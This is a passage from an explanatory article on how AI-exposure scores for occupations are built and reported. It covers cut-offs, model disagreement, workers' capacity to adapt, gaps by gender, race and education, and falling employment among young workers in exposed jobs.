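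The main weakness of the weights is that O\*NET records how often people do a task but not how long it takes. Bouquet and Sheffi therefore assume that all tasks in an occupation take equally long each time someone does them. If answering an e-mail in office B took eight times as long as either of the other tasks, the clerks' score there would be 0.50 instead of 0.21. To test the assumption, Bouquet and Sheffi adjusted the weights as if non-routine tasks took longer than routine ones. The original weights explained 86% of the variation in the adjusted weights when non-routine tasks took twice as long, but only 56% when they took five times as long. Rare tasks that take days, such as preparing annual accounts, are most likely to get too little weight.

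O\*NET's surveys show directly that jobs with the same title differ. Even a core task can be absent from the jobs of as many as a third of the workers surveyed in an occupation. But the published figures summarize each task separately, so they don't show which tasks the same worker does. If 60% of an occupation's workers do one exposed task and 60% do another, the share who do both could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

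## What changes when a score is cut into high and low exposure?

In the bookkeeper and warehouse worker example, a job counted as high-risk if it scored above 0.7. Many published figures on AI exposure also give the share of workers above a cut-off. A cut-off groups jobs into two categories and ignores the differences within each. With a cut-off of 0.5, a job at 0.51 counts the same as one at 0.95 but differently from one at 0.49.

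Two groups with the same average exposure can therefore look very different. For example, an invented office has five women and five men, each with an individual score.

| Group | Individual scores | Average | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 | 100% | 0% |
| Men | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.4 | 40% | 40% |

An analyst who uses a cut-off of 0.5 would report that 40% of the men and none of the women are highly exposed. With a cut-off of 0.25, the women would look far more exposed than the men.

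Something like this happens whenever two groups have equal averages but different spreads. Write $S_g(c)$ for the share of group $g$ that scores above a cut-off $c$. If scores run from 0 to 1, the group's average is the area under the curve of $S_g(c)$:

$$E_g=\int_0^1 S_g(c)\,dc$$

Equal averages mean equal areas, so if men are ahead at one cut-off, women must be ahead at another.

### Nine AI models and the same British jobs

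Henseke and colleagues had nine AI models rate British jobs using the same tasks, rubric and occupational descriptions. Under 0.1% of jobs scored above 0.5 with one model, but 38% did with another. The models' rankings were much more similar, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92 for every pair of models across the 1,100 combinations of task and occupational group.

Average exposure ranged only from 0.29 to 0.46, but many jobs score close to the average, so a modest shift can move many of them above the 0.5 cutoff. If job scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.12, about the spread that two of the models produced, raising the average from 0.29 to 0.46 would increase the share of jobs above the cutoff from 4% to 37%.

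Changing the rubric has a similar effect. When Henseke and colleagues required AI to save half the time a task takes, instead of a quarter, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%. Workers stayed in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.91). The average score also hardly moved, at 0.39 under the stricter rule and between 0.38 and 0.43 when the same model applied the looser rule in four different wordings.

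Nobody can observe exposure directly, so it is hard to say which model has the level right. Comparing the scores with workers' reports of using AI doesn't help, because that only tests whether AI users tend to score higher than other workers, and all nine models do about equally well on this test. Choosing the newest model doesn't help either, because the averages don't move consistently from one version to the next. Those from Google's three models fell from 0.40 to 0.38 and then 0.29, while those from OpenAI's models rose from 0.35 to 0.46 and then returned to 0.35.

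The percentile ranks that Henseke and colleagues use instead are quite stable for broad groups. Higher managers, professionals and technicians average the 69th percentile of exposure, and stay between the 66th and 72nd in every model. The ranks of single occupations vary more. Media professionals rank anywhere from 1st to 15th of 78, partly because the survey includes only 34 of them.

Even when occupations are ranked by exposure, some results still depend on which model is used. Henseke and colleagues compared occupations about 50 percentile points apart in exposure and found that pay in the more exposed ones fell by about 2% relative to the others after 2022. The estimate was between 1.8% and 2.2% for all nine models, although the decline had begun before ChatGPT, so it may have little to do with AI. The models differed more on new job adverts. After the researchers accounted for how common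 home working is in each occupation, adverts for exposed occupations showed a significant relative rise with seven models and a very slight fall with two. Exposure and home working have a correlation of 0.82 across occupations, so accounting for home working leaves little variation in exposure to compare, and disagreements between the models make up more of what remains.

Averaging several models reduces these disagreements. Reliability is 0.75 for a single model's ratings and 0.96 for the average of all nine models, on a scale where 1 is perfectly reliable. But averaging would not remove errors that the models share, and models that learned from the same articles about AI and jobs could well share some.

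### Credit for software that nobody has built yet

The count also depends on the credit given to tasks that AI could speed up only with further software or the ability to read images. Eloundou and colleagues usually set this credit at one half. The clerks in the invented town have one such task, and their score is $0.4+0.4\delta$, where $\delta$ is the credit. Raising the credit from 0.2 to 0.3 raises their score from 0.48 to 0.52. With a cut-off of 0.5, this increases the share of highly exposed women in the town from zero to 80%, and of highly exposed men from zero to 30%. The gap between the women's and men's average scores grows only from 0.14 to 0.16.

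Mouchel and colleagues measured the effect on US employment figures. They had seven openly available AI models label O\*NET's 18,796 pairs of occupation and task. They gave the models a rubric updated for 2026 AI systems, recent news and research on AI, and details of each occupation's working conditions. They built two indices, one that averages the seven models equally and one that weights them to resemble recorded use of Claude. The table shows how many US workers, in millions, are in occupations that score above 0.5.

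| Credit | Eloundou and colleagues | New index, equal weights | New index, fitted to Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

With the 2023 labels, the number of highly exposed workers can range from 5.5 million to 74.1 million, or about 4% to 57% of the workers covered. Average exposure rises less than fourfold over the same range, from 0.146 to 0.557, while the count rises more than thirteenfold. The new indices are less sensitive because the newer models put only 12% to 24% of tasks in the disputed category, compared with 41% in the 2023 labels. Most of the newer models also gave more tasks full credit.

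The choice of credit determines whether the newer labels raise or lower the number of exposed workers. Both new indices give more exposed workers than the old one at a credit of 0 and fewer at a credit of 1. At the usual 0.5, one gives more and the other fewer.

Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right credit, because it depends on how much unrealised potential should count as exposure today. Henseke and colleagues' results support this argument. They tried to estimate the credit from workers' reported AI use, and two of their nine models implied about 0.33, but the estimates across all nine ranged from slightly below zero to above 2. Replacing 0.5 with the estimated credit also barely changed how well exposure predicted AI use. Even a precise estimate would describe only present use. Someone who wants to know what workers could do with a chatbot this year has good reason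 to use a credit near 0, while a government planning ten years of retraining might prefer one near 1.

The choice of index also changes how exposure varies with pay. Mouchel and colleagues divided workers into fifths by their occupation's median wage, using a credit of 0.5.

| Workers by pay | Average, Eloundou and colleagues | Average, fitted to Claude use | Above 0.5, Eloundou and colleagues | Above 0.5, fitted to Claude use |
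|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 0.177 | 0.086 | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| Second | 0.309 | 0.205 | 33.7% | 23.9% |
| Middle | 0.332 | 0.222 | 25.2% | 21.9% |
| Fourth | 0.437 | 0.349 | 40.8% | 30.6% |
| Highest fifth | 0.498 | 0.418 | 34.2% | 38.4% |

The highest-paid fifth has a lower average exposure in the new index than in the old one, but a larger share of its workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5. In the old index, average exposure rises steadily with pay, while the share above 0.5 rises and falls, peaking in the fourth pay group. In the index fitted to Claude use, the highest-paid fifth is about 5 times as exposed on average as the lowest-paid fifth, but about 77 times as likely to work in an occupation above 0.5. A retraining programme open only to those occupations would exclude nearly all of the lowest-paid workers, although their average exposure isn't zero.

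These counts apply the cut-off to whole occupations, so they can also misclassify individual workers, as happened with the bookkeepers.

### Exposure and the capacity to adapt

Some researchers add a second measure, to separate exposed workers who could probably cope with losing their job from those who would struggle. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 occupations on four characteristics:

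- the median worker's savings and other easily accessible wealth, minus unsecured debts
- how similar the occupation's skills are to those needed in other jobs, especially growing ones
- how densely concentrated employment is in the areas where its workers live
- the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score

They put the four on a common scale, averaged them with equal weights and converted the result to a percentile of the workforce. They took exposure from Eloundou and colleagues, at half credit.

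The most exposed quarter of the workforce, with exposure scores of 0.46 or higher, contains 37.1 million workers. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt, and 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for capacity. If exposure and capacity were unrelated, the figures would be about 18.6 million and 9.3 million. Highly exposed workers are therefore better placed to adapt than the average worker, mainly because they tend to have more savings and work in denser labour markets.

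The 6.1 million are in just ten occupations, mostly clerical, and the number depends heavily on the cutoff for "low capacity". The figures for a fifth and a third in the next table come from adding up the occupations that Manning and Aguirre list.

| Low capacity means | Highly exposed workers with low capacity |
|---|---|
| The bottom fifth | 2.3 million |
| The bottom quarter | 6.1 million |
| The bottom third | 7.4 million |
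| The bottom half | 10.6 million |

Most of the jump between a fifth and a quarter comes from the 2.5 million general office clerks, who are at the 22nd percentile. The nearly one million receptionists, at the 30th, just miss being counted among the 6.1 million. The finding that exposure and capacity rise together held up when Manning and Aguirre calculated capacity in other ways. The rankings of individual occupations are more sensitive to the method, which matters a great deal because the total comes from just ten occupations.

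Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, estimate that 86% of the 6.1 million are women. This figure describes who works in the ten occupations. Everyone in an occupation gets the same capacity score, so the figure doesn't show that the women in them have less capacity than the men. As an example of how much a shared score can hide, Manning and colleagues note that a 30-year-old network architect in San Francisco with varied experience probably has better prospects than a 56-year-old one who has always worked for the same small company in a smaller market. The savings figure is also imprecise for some occupations, since the minimum was only 15 survey respondents.

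Local figures have the same weakness. Across 927 American urban areas, the share of workers in occupations with high exposure and low capacity ranges from 2.4% to 6.9%, and it is highest in college towns and state capitals. A secretary in Laramie, Wyoming, gets the same capacity score as one in New York, even though local job density is one of the score's four components. These figures therefore show where clerical jobs are concentrated, but not how much harder it may be to find another job in Laramie.

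The capacity index also relies on studies of people who lost their jobs while most similar jobs survived. If AI reduced demand for many clerical occupations at once, skills that transfer between them would be worth much less.

### Why another version gives 3.3 million

Manning and Aguirre published a version of the study as a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2026). This version covers fewer occupations and puts only 3.3 million workers in the exposed, low-capacity group.

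| | Version with 356 occupations | Version with 300 occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Share of US workforce covered | 95.9% | 91.9% |
| Most exposed quarter | 37.1 million | 34.7 million |
| Of these, above-median capacity | 26.5 million | 23.9 million |
| Of these, neither above-median nor low | 4.5 million | 7.5 million |
| Of these, low capacity | 6.1 million | 3.3 million |

Manning and Aguirre don't explain the difference in the abstract of either version. Leaving out occupations with the cut-offs unchanged could not have added workers to any category, but the group between low and above-median capacity grew by 3.0 million, so some occupations must have changed category. The scores or the definition of low capacity may have changed. The cut-offs are also percentiles, so they may have shifted because the set of occupations changed.

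The most obvious explanation for the smaller low-capacity group is a change involving office clerks. If they had dropped out of the sample or moved just above the 25th percentile, that alone would account for 2.5 million of the 2.8 million missing workers. This is only a guess, but it shows how a revision to one large occupation could nearly halve a headline figure.

### What to publish instead of one share

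The most informative way to compare groups is to plot the share of each group above every cut-off as a curve, or at least to report the shares at several cut-offs. Sometimes one group is ahead or level throughout, as in the invented town, where women are ahead at every cut-off from 0.2 up to 0.6 and level with men everywhere else. It is then true at any cut-off that women there have more exposed occupations, and this also holds for any AI rater that puts the jobs in the same order, however high or low its scores. In the invented office, the curves cross, so it would be more accurate to say that men's scores are more spread out.

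Ranks are more useful when raters agree on the order of jobs but not on the level of exposure, as with the nine models in Britain. They work well for testing, for example, whether more exposed occupations have slower pay growth. But they cannot show how many people are exposed. The most exposed quarter of the workforce will always contain about a quarter of the workers, whether AI could speed up half of their tasks or a twentieth. If better AI raised every job's score without changing the order, a monitoring system based only on ranks would show no change.

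Ranking jobs also discards the distances between their scores. If we rank the ten people in the invented office from 1 (least exposed) to 10 (most exposed), the women's average rank is 6 and the men's is 5. Women now look more exposed, although the average scores are equal, because the ranks don't show how far the two most exposed men score above everyone else.

The distances between occupations' scores can carry information that is lost when the scores are converted to ranks. Mouchel and colleagues compared occupations' scores with recorded Claude use. The index fitted to that use had a correlation of 0.686 with it, against 0.640 for the scores of Eloundou and colleagues, but the rank correlations were almost identical, at 0.702 and 0.701. Nearly all of the improvement was in the spacing of the scores.

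Ranks also depend on some of the choices made in building the scores. The rank correlation between the fitted index and the older scores is 0.92 when tasks that need further software get the usual half credit, but only 0.54 when they get none.

A single cut-off is sometimes unavoidable, such as when a training programme has to decide who is eligible. Administrators could set it by the number of places they can fund, and publish how many workers fall just on either side. With such a count, readers of Manning and Aguirre would have known that 3.8 million of the 6.1 million workers in the low-capacity group were within about three percentile points of the cut-off.

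## Are women, minorities or graduates more exposed to AI?

In British and American data, graduates are much more exposed to generative AI than other workers. In the United States, white and especially Asian workers tend to hold jobs that are more exposed than those of Black and Hispanic workers. Published findings on women and men range from no difference to women being about twice as likely as men to be highly exposed. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers counted different things.

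### Conflicting findings on women and men

In an ILO study, Gmyrek and colleagues classified 41% of women's employment in high-income countries into one of four exposure categories, compared with 28% of men's. In March 2026, the ILO reported that 29% of female-dominated occupations are exposed to generative AI, compared with 16% of male-dominated ones. In the highest exposure categories, the shares are 16% and 3%.

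The OECD policy brief *Algorithm and Eve* concludes that women and men face roughly the same exposure to AI. A German Institute for Economic Research study, *AI transformation potential impacts both men and women in the labor market* (Sondergeld, Wrohlich and Redelings, 2026), found no linear relationship between the share of women in an occupation and how far AI could transform it.

The gap between women's and men's exposure also differs between Sweden and Britain. *Pre-AI Sorting, Post-AI Inequality* (Gardberg, Heyman and colleagues, 2026) used the 2021 records of 2.5 million Swedish workers and found an average exposure of 0.548 for women and 0.448 for men, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Britain, Henseke and colleagues found that women rank 0.04 percentile points above men, and the gap was no more than two points in either direction with any of their nine AI models.

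| Source | What it compares | Weighting | What the index measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmyrek and colleagues | Women's and men's employment worldwide | By employment | How far AI could automate tasks | Women more exposed |
| ILO | Female- and male-dominated occupations | One per occupation | Exposure to generative AI, in categories | Female-dominated occupations more exposed |
| OECD | Occupations in 22 countries | Each country equally | Overlap between AI's abilities and those a job needs | Roughly equal |
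| Sondergeld and colleagues | 30 German occupational groups | One per group | Share of skills AI could mostly or wholly perform | No linear relationship |
| Gardberg and colleagues | Workers in 365 Swedish occupations | By employment | Language models' relevance to the abilities a job needs | Women 0.10 higher |
| Henseke and colleagues | 5,784 British workers | Survey weights | Time AI could save on each worker's own tasks | No difference in average rank |

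Differences between countries explain only part of why studies disagree on whether women are more exposed than men. Gmyrek and colleagues found that the gap between women and men widens as countries get richer, because richer countries have more clerical, financial and customer service jobs. The gap is especially wide in Europe and Central Asia, where 39% of women's employment is exposed, compared with 26% of men's. Yet the OECD found almost no gap, even though 21 of the 22 countries it studied are in Europe.

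### Counting occupations instead of workers

When the ILO counts occupations, one with 10,000 workers gets the same weight as one with a million. Suppose a country has ten female-dominated occupations and three of them, or 30%, are exposed. If each exposed occupation employs 10,000 people and each of the others employs 100,000, 4% of the workers in these occupations are exposed. If each exposed occupation employs 100,000 and each of the others 10,000, the share of occupations is still 30%, but 81% of the workers are exposed.

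The gender gap in the highest exposure categories depends heavily on whether we count occupations or workers. By the ILO's figures of 16% and 3%, female-dominated occupations are about five times as likely to be highly exposed as male-dominated ones. But when Gmyrek and colleagues count workers, the top two categories contain 10.4% of women's employment worldwide and 5.5% of men's, a ratio of about two. The two comparisons cover different countries, but we would expect counting workers to give a smaller ratio. It includes the many women and men who work in the same mixed occupations, which narrows the gap, while a comparison of female-dominated with male-dominated occupations leaves them out.

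In Germany, comparing only female-dominated and male-dominated occupations would leave out some of the work most exposed to AI. Sondergeld and colleagues call an occupation female-dominated if at least 70% of its workers are women, and male-dominated if at least 70% are men. Of the country's 30 largest occupational groups, nine are female-dominated, ten are male-dominated and eleven are mixed. The mixed groups include accounting, marketing and banking, which are among the most exposed.

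The ILO's March 2026 announcement says 41% of all jobs in high-income countries are exposed, but the 2025 study gives 41% for women and 34% for all workers. UN News (2025) also reported 34% for all workers. The ILO may have updated its estimate, or somebody may have mistaken the figure for women for the overall figure.

The OECD and the German researchers looked for a trend across occupations. This can answer a question about workers, but only if larger occupations count for more. Let $x_k$ be the share of women in occupation $k$, $p$ their share of the whole workforce, and $b$ the slope of a straight line that predicts an occupation's exposure from its share of women. If the slope and the variance both weight occupations by employment, the gap between women's and men's average scores is

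$$E_w-E_m=b\cdot\frac{\operatorname{Var}(x_k)}{p(1-p)}$$

The fraction measures segregation, from 0 if women make up the same share of every occupation to 1 if women and men never share an occupation. A flat weighted line therefore means that the averages for women and men are equal, but an unweighted line can be flat even when a few very large occupations create a gap. The OECD's trend comes from averages in which Estonia counts as much as the United States, so it does not describe the workforce of any one country or of the 22 countries combined.

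### Equal averages and unequal tails

The German data show how one study can support several answers. Their exposure scores come from an index by the job site Indeed, which extracted about 2,900 skills from millions of American job adverts. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, judged how well generative AI could apply each skill and whether it required physical work. An occupation's score is the share of its skills that AI could perform entirely or with human supervision, with more weight on skills that adverts mention more often.

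Software development has the highest exposure score, at 83.7%. Childcare, where over 90% of workers are women, and construction, where over 95% are men, both score low. Most high-scoring groups have a more even mix of men and women, so a chart of exposure against the share of women looks like an upside-down U. A straight line fitted to it can be flat even though exposure varies greatly between occupations.

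Sondergeld and colleagues also report how women and men are spread across the scores.

| Share of an occupation's skills that AI could mostly or wholly perform | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 13% | 13% |
| 30–40% | 19% | 29% |
| 60–70% | 23% | 12% |
| 70–80% | 7% | 7% |
| Over 80% (software development) | 0.6% | 2% |

The remaining 37% or so of each sex work in occupations with other scores. With a cut-off of 60%, about 31% of women and 21% of men count as highly exposed. At 70%, the figures are about 8% and 9%. At 80%, men are more than three times as likely as women to count as highly exposed.

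Women's and men's average scores are much closer. If everyone in the table is at the middle of their band, and the remaining women and men have the same average score, women's overall average is two to three percentage points higher than men's. This rough estimate is compatible with the study's two main statements, that there is no clear correlation and that women tend to be better represented in occupations with higher scores.

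Thirty groups may also be too few. If a group called "healthcare" contains both nurses and medical secretaries, both get the same score, although Gmyrek and colleagues put medical secretaries in their second-highest category. More detailed German data could widen the gap, close it or reverse it, as pairing the four invented occupations in different ways did. The scores also assume that a German accountant needs the skills that American employers advertise for.

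### Which jobs each index puts at the top

The indices disagree about which jobs are most exposed, and this affects whether women or men are over-represented among the most exposed workers. In the ILO's index, an occupation's category depends on the average score of its tasks and on how much those scores vary. The top category contains only 13 occupations, most of them clerical, such as data entry clerks (0.70), typists (0.65) and payroll clerks (0.61). Receptionists have an average of 0.57 and more varied scores, and are one category lower. An index like this helps identify jobs that AI could largely automate, many of which are office jobs held by women.

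IT professionals, chief executives, and science and engineering professionals are the most exposed to AI on the OECD's measure, and women make up less than 35% of each group. But women also hold most of the highly exposed clerical jobs and more than half of business professional jobs, which helps explain why the overall trend is flat.

The British index ranks research and development managers, IT professionals and media professionals highest. Because it measures time saved, it can give a high score to work that still needs a person throughout. This may be why it shows no gap in average rank between women and men in Britain, while the ILO lists the United Kingdom among the countries where more than 40% of women's employment is exposed. The results may also differ because the ILO counts workers above a cut-off, while the British figure averages ranks.

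The Swedish study is closest in method to the OECD's, since both compare what AI can do with the abilities a job requires. In Sweden, however, women make up about 20% of workers in the least exposed twentieth of the workforce and over 60% in the most exposed. The Swedish scores focus on language models, while the OECD's cover AI more broadly. Gmyrek and colleagues note that narrowing this type of index to generative AI does not greatly change which occupations are exposed, so weighting and country probably matter too. Nobody has changed these factors one at a time, so we can't say how much each contributes.

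### What remains after statistical controls

Gardberg and colleagues tested how much of the Swedish gap in AI exposure comes from women and men having different backgrounds and employers. The gap starts at 10 points on a 100-point scale. It falls to just under 7 between women and men with the same level of education, to about 5 after also accounting for industry and public employment, and to 3.7 after accounting for the firm. Women therefore still tend to work in more exposed occupations than similarly educated men in the same firm.

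Also controlling for occupation would reduce the gap to exactly zero, but only because the index gives everyone in an occupation the same score. The OECD acknowledges this limit, noting that a female scientist in an entry-level job at a manufacturing plant may do considerably different work from a more experienced male colleague.

Greater exposure is not necessarily a disadvantage. In the Swedish data, more exposed occupations paid more in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Women earned 8.7% less than men overall, but 15.4% less than men in equally exposed occupations.

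Gardberg and colleagues then simulated five years in which pay changed by 3% a year in the most exposed occupation and by proportionally less in the others. If AI raised pay in every occupation, the pay gap between women and men would shrink by about 17%. If AI lowered pay in every occupation, the gap would grow by about 20%. The simulation keeps everyone in the same occupation, so it is an illustration and not a forecast.

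### Age, ethnicity and education in Britain

Because Henseke and colleagues score each job from the worker's own answers, they can compare people within and across occupations. In their data, education matters far more for AI exposure than sex, age or ethnicity.

| Comparison | Difference in exposure rank, in percentile points |
|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.04 |
| White and ethnic minority workers | 3.7 |
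| Aged 60–65, compared with 20–29 | 5.0 higher |
| Aged 30–59, compared with 20–29 | 6.9 to 7.8 higher |
| Graduates, compared with workers with secondary qualifications | 25.3 higher |
| Workers below secondary level, compared with secondary | 11.9 lower |

The ethnic difference is not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056). Comparing people within the same detailed occupation shrinks every initially significant gap by at least 86%, or by at least 65% with the AI model least favourable to this result. Only the graduate gap, at 2.7 points, is still distinguishable from zero. Graduates are therefore more exposed mainly because they work in different occupations, and only slightly because they do different tasks within the same occupation.

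The British result is evidence about differences within occupations, whereas the Swedish index would automatically show none. But the British index probably understates these differences, because it misses variation in how much AI helps colleagues who do the same task. For example, graduates may write more complicated reports than their colleagues.

As in the Berkeley admissions case, a comparison within occupations also leaves out any unfairness in how people came to be in them.

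### Race and education in the United States

*AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks* (Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns, 2025), a working paper from the think tank Washington Center for Equitable Growth, uses conversations with Claude to measure American workers' exposure to AI. White and especially Asian workers tend to be in more exposed occupations, and Black and Hispanic workers in less exposed ones. Thirty percent of people with at least a bachelor's degree work in high-exposure jobs.

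The newer study updated a 2023 study by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Pew's researchers had used their own judgement to rate the exposure of 41 broad work activities, and counted the top quarter of occupations as highly exposed. Those occupations employed 27% of workers with at least a bachelor's degree but only about 3% of those who had not finished high school. Both studies found the same broad racial pattern, which is somewhat reassuring because they measured exposure so differently.

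The newer measure, however, has an unusual weakness. It scores an occupation by its share of all Claude conversations, so the score depends on how broadly the classification defines the occupation. O\*NET has 37 occupations for college teachers of different subjects, each with between 0.3% and 1.2% of conversations. The American household survey that records race and sex puts them all in one category. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns add up the teachers' shares and get 20%, almost three times the 7.2% for software developers. If the survey kept the subjects separate, software developers would rank far above every type of college teacher.

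Averaging the scores would avoid this problem, because merging equally exposed occupations would not change their score. Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns recognise that no type of teacher is "20% exposed", and interpret the figure as the occupation's share of AI's total effect on American work. That share is a reasonable measure of where AI use is concentrated, but a poor one for comparing how exposed individual workers are, since a large occupation can have a high score simply because it has many workers.

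*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* provides a check that doesn't depend on Claude conversations. It forms two groups of occupations by splitting at the median on two AI exposure indices and on working conditions, such as hazards, noise and repetitive work. One group has low exposure on both indices and worse conditions, and the other has high exposure on both and better conditions.

| Share of workers who are | Less exposed, worse conditions | More exposed, better conditions |
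|---|---|---|
| Women | 36.9% | 56.1% |
| Black | 16.2% | 10.9% |
| Asian | 4.2% | 7.7% |
| Hispanic (of any race) | 26.2% | 13.5% |

The differences would probably be smaller if exposure alone had determined the groups. The figures also cover only occupations whose names matched in two datasets. These occupations account for 69% of employment in the less exposed group and 77% in the more exposed one. Even so, the pattern agrees with the other two American studies.

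The table also shows that combining minorities into a single category can hide large differences between them. Black and Asian workers together make up 20.4% of the less exposed group and 18.6% of the more exposed one, which looks like a small difference. But Black workers are considerably under-represented in the more exposed group, while Asian workers' share of it is almost twice their share of the less exposed group. Britain's 3.7-point gap between white and ethnic minority workers could likewise be an average of very different gaps for different minorities.

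### Combining race, sex and education

Chanoi and Bangert-Drowns found that women are more exposed than men in every racial group except Asian workers, among whom men are more exposed. Comparing only women with men overall, or only racial groups with each other, would hide this exception. The differences between women and men are not statistically significant for Black workers, Native Americans or people of more than one race.

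Education may explain the exception. Among highly educated Americans, women and men are about equally exposed. Asian men are more likely than Asian women to be highly educated, whereas in the country as a whole women are more likely than men to be.

Women's higher average exposure could reverse where a larger share of men than women are graduates, as an invented example shows. Suppose graduates of both sexes have an average exposure of 0.5, while non-graduate women average 0.3 and non-graduate men 0.2. In a community where 40% of both sexes are graduates, women average 0.38 and men 0.32. In a community where 50% of women and 75% of men are graduates, women average 0.40 and men about 0.43. Women in the second community are less exposed overall, even though they are at least as exposed as men with the same education.

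The gap in AI exposure between American women and men therefore lies mainly among people without much higher education. Similarly, the OECD reports that many women without degrees have highly exposed clerical jobs, while many men without degrees drive vehicles, operate machines or work in construction, where exposure is low. Clerical workers also make up most of the highly exposed Americans with little capacity to adapt, 86% of whom are women. Comparing all women with all men combines this large difference with the near-equality among graduates.

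Dividing workers by race and sex shows who holds which jobs, but not whether AI affects a Black woman and a white man differently when both are payroll clerks.

### Women and men in the same occupation

Surveys of AI use can detect differences that occupation-level scores miss. In the best-known early study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations. Half had tried ChatGPT, according to Chicago Booth's *Which Workers Are Embracing AI?*. The OECD reports that women were 20 percentage points less likely to have used it than men in the same occupation. The gap was still 17 points among workers in the same workplace with the same mix of tasks. A later version of the research, cited in *From Exposure to Adoption*, puts the gap in use of generative AI for work at 16 points.

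Differences in tasks and workplaces therefore explain only a small part of the original gap in use, so even a perfect measure of these workers' tasks would miss most of it. Women were more likely to say they needed training, while men who didn't use the technology more often blamed their employer's restrictions.

Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), based on a February 2026 survey of 5,119 American adults, shows a smaller overall gender gap in AI use than earlier figures.

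| Measure | Men | Women | Gap in percentage points | How much less likely women are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any chatbot use, 2024 | 39% | 28% | 11 | 28% |
| Any chatbot use, 2026 | 50% | 47% | 3 | 6% |
| Daily chatbot use, 2026 | 27% | 20% | 7 | 26% |
| Use for work tasks, employed adults, 2026 | 40% | 35% | 5 | 13% |

The gap between women and men in any use of AI has almost closed, although some of the change could be because Pew changed the question between the two surveys. The gap in daily use is larger. Whether women have caught up therefore depends partly on whether any use counts or only daily use. It also depends on the product, because equal shares of women and men use ChatGPT but men are more than twice as likely to use Claude.

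The last two columns of the table also help readers avoid the common mistake of confusing relative differences with percentage-point gaps. *Women 20% Less Likely to Use Generative AI Than Men, Study Finds* (Jackson, 2025) describes an analysis of 18 studies covering more than 140,000 people. Its 20% is a relative difference, so if 50% of men use AI, 40% of women do, a gap of 10 percentage points. The Danish gap of 20 percentage points is much larger. If half of all workers had tried ChatGPT and there were equal numbers of men and women, a 20-point gap would mean that 60% of men and 40% of women had tried it, so women would be a third less likely to have done so.

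In the European survey used in *From Exposure to Adoption*, 12% of workers used generative AI for their job in 2024, and the gap in use between women and men was concentrated in the most exposed occupations. This is partly because the gap can't be large where few workers use AI. If half of an occupation's workers are women and 3% of all its workers use AI, the gap cannot exceed 6 percentage points, even if every user is a man. An average across all occupations would make the gap look small and hide the occupations where it is largest.

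Education has a similar effect. In the same European data, AI use rises more steeply with exposure among workers with higher education. Graduates are therefore more likely both to work in exposed jobs and to use AI in them.

In Germany, the gender gap in AI use can reverse depending on the type of work, which an overall average would hide. Sondergeld and colleagues cite evidence that women use AI at work less than men overall. But a researcher interviewed in IAB-Forum, the magazine of Germany's Institute for Employment Research, says that women use AI tools more often than men for analytical tasks and at almost the same rate for teaching.

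Equal use overall can even hide a gap in every occupation. Suppose a town has 100 working women and 100 working men.

| Occupation | Women | Women who use AI | Men | Men who use AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workers | 60 | 30 (50%) | 40 | 24 (60%) |
| Manual workers | 40 | 4 (10%) | 60 | 9 (15%) |
| Everyone | 100 | 34 (34%) | 100 | 33 (33%) |

Women are less likely than men to use AI in both occupations, but slightly more likely overall, because more of them work in offices. American women also tend to hold more exposed jobs than men, so the 5-point gap in Pew's figures for work tasks could be smaller than the typical gap between women and men in the same job. Pew didn't split the figures by occupation, so they can't show whether women are catching up with men in the same job.

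## Why did overall employment figures miss the change among young workers?

Totals can hide changes over time as well as differences between groups. American employment kept growing after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that employment had fallen among workers in their early twenties with AI-exposed jobs. They detected the fall by splitting employment by age and exposure at the same time. They first published the result in August 2025, and a revision a year later extends it to June 2026.

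The economists' records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms. They include only firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that ADP gaining or losing a customer doesn't look like a change in employment. This leaves 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. The economists divide these workers into six age bands, from 22–25 to 50 and over, and divide occupations into fifths using the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues.

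| Workers | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Everyone | +6% |
| Most exposed fifth, all ages | +4% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |

Splitting employment by exposure alone shows slightly slower growth in the most exposed jobs, and splitting it by age alone shows a small decline among young workers. The 11% fall among young workers in the most exposed jobs appears only when the data are split by both. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment among people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of jobs grew by about 10%.

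The study's headline finding is that employment of young workers in exposed jobs is 19% lower than it would be if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. For every 100 such workers in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026, when keeping pace would have meant 110. The gap opened mainly because firms hired fewer young people into exposed occupations, so the 19% is not the share of workers who lost their jobs. The rate at which workers left their firms fell in both the most and the least exposed jobs.

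### How the fall disappears in the total

Growth in total employment, like a group's exposure score, is a weighted average. Each cell contributes its growth multiplied by its starting share of workers, so even a large change in a small cell has little effect on the total. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022. The next table assumes that this age group made up exactly 10% of the sample and calculates the older group's growth from the total.

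| Workers | Share at the start | Growth | Contribution to total growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
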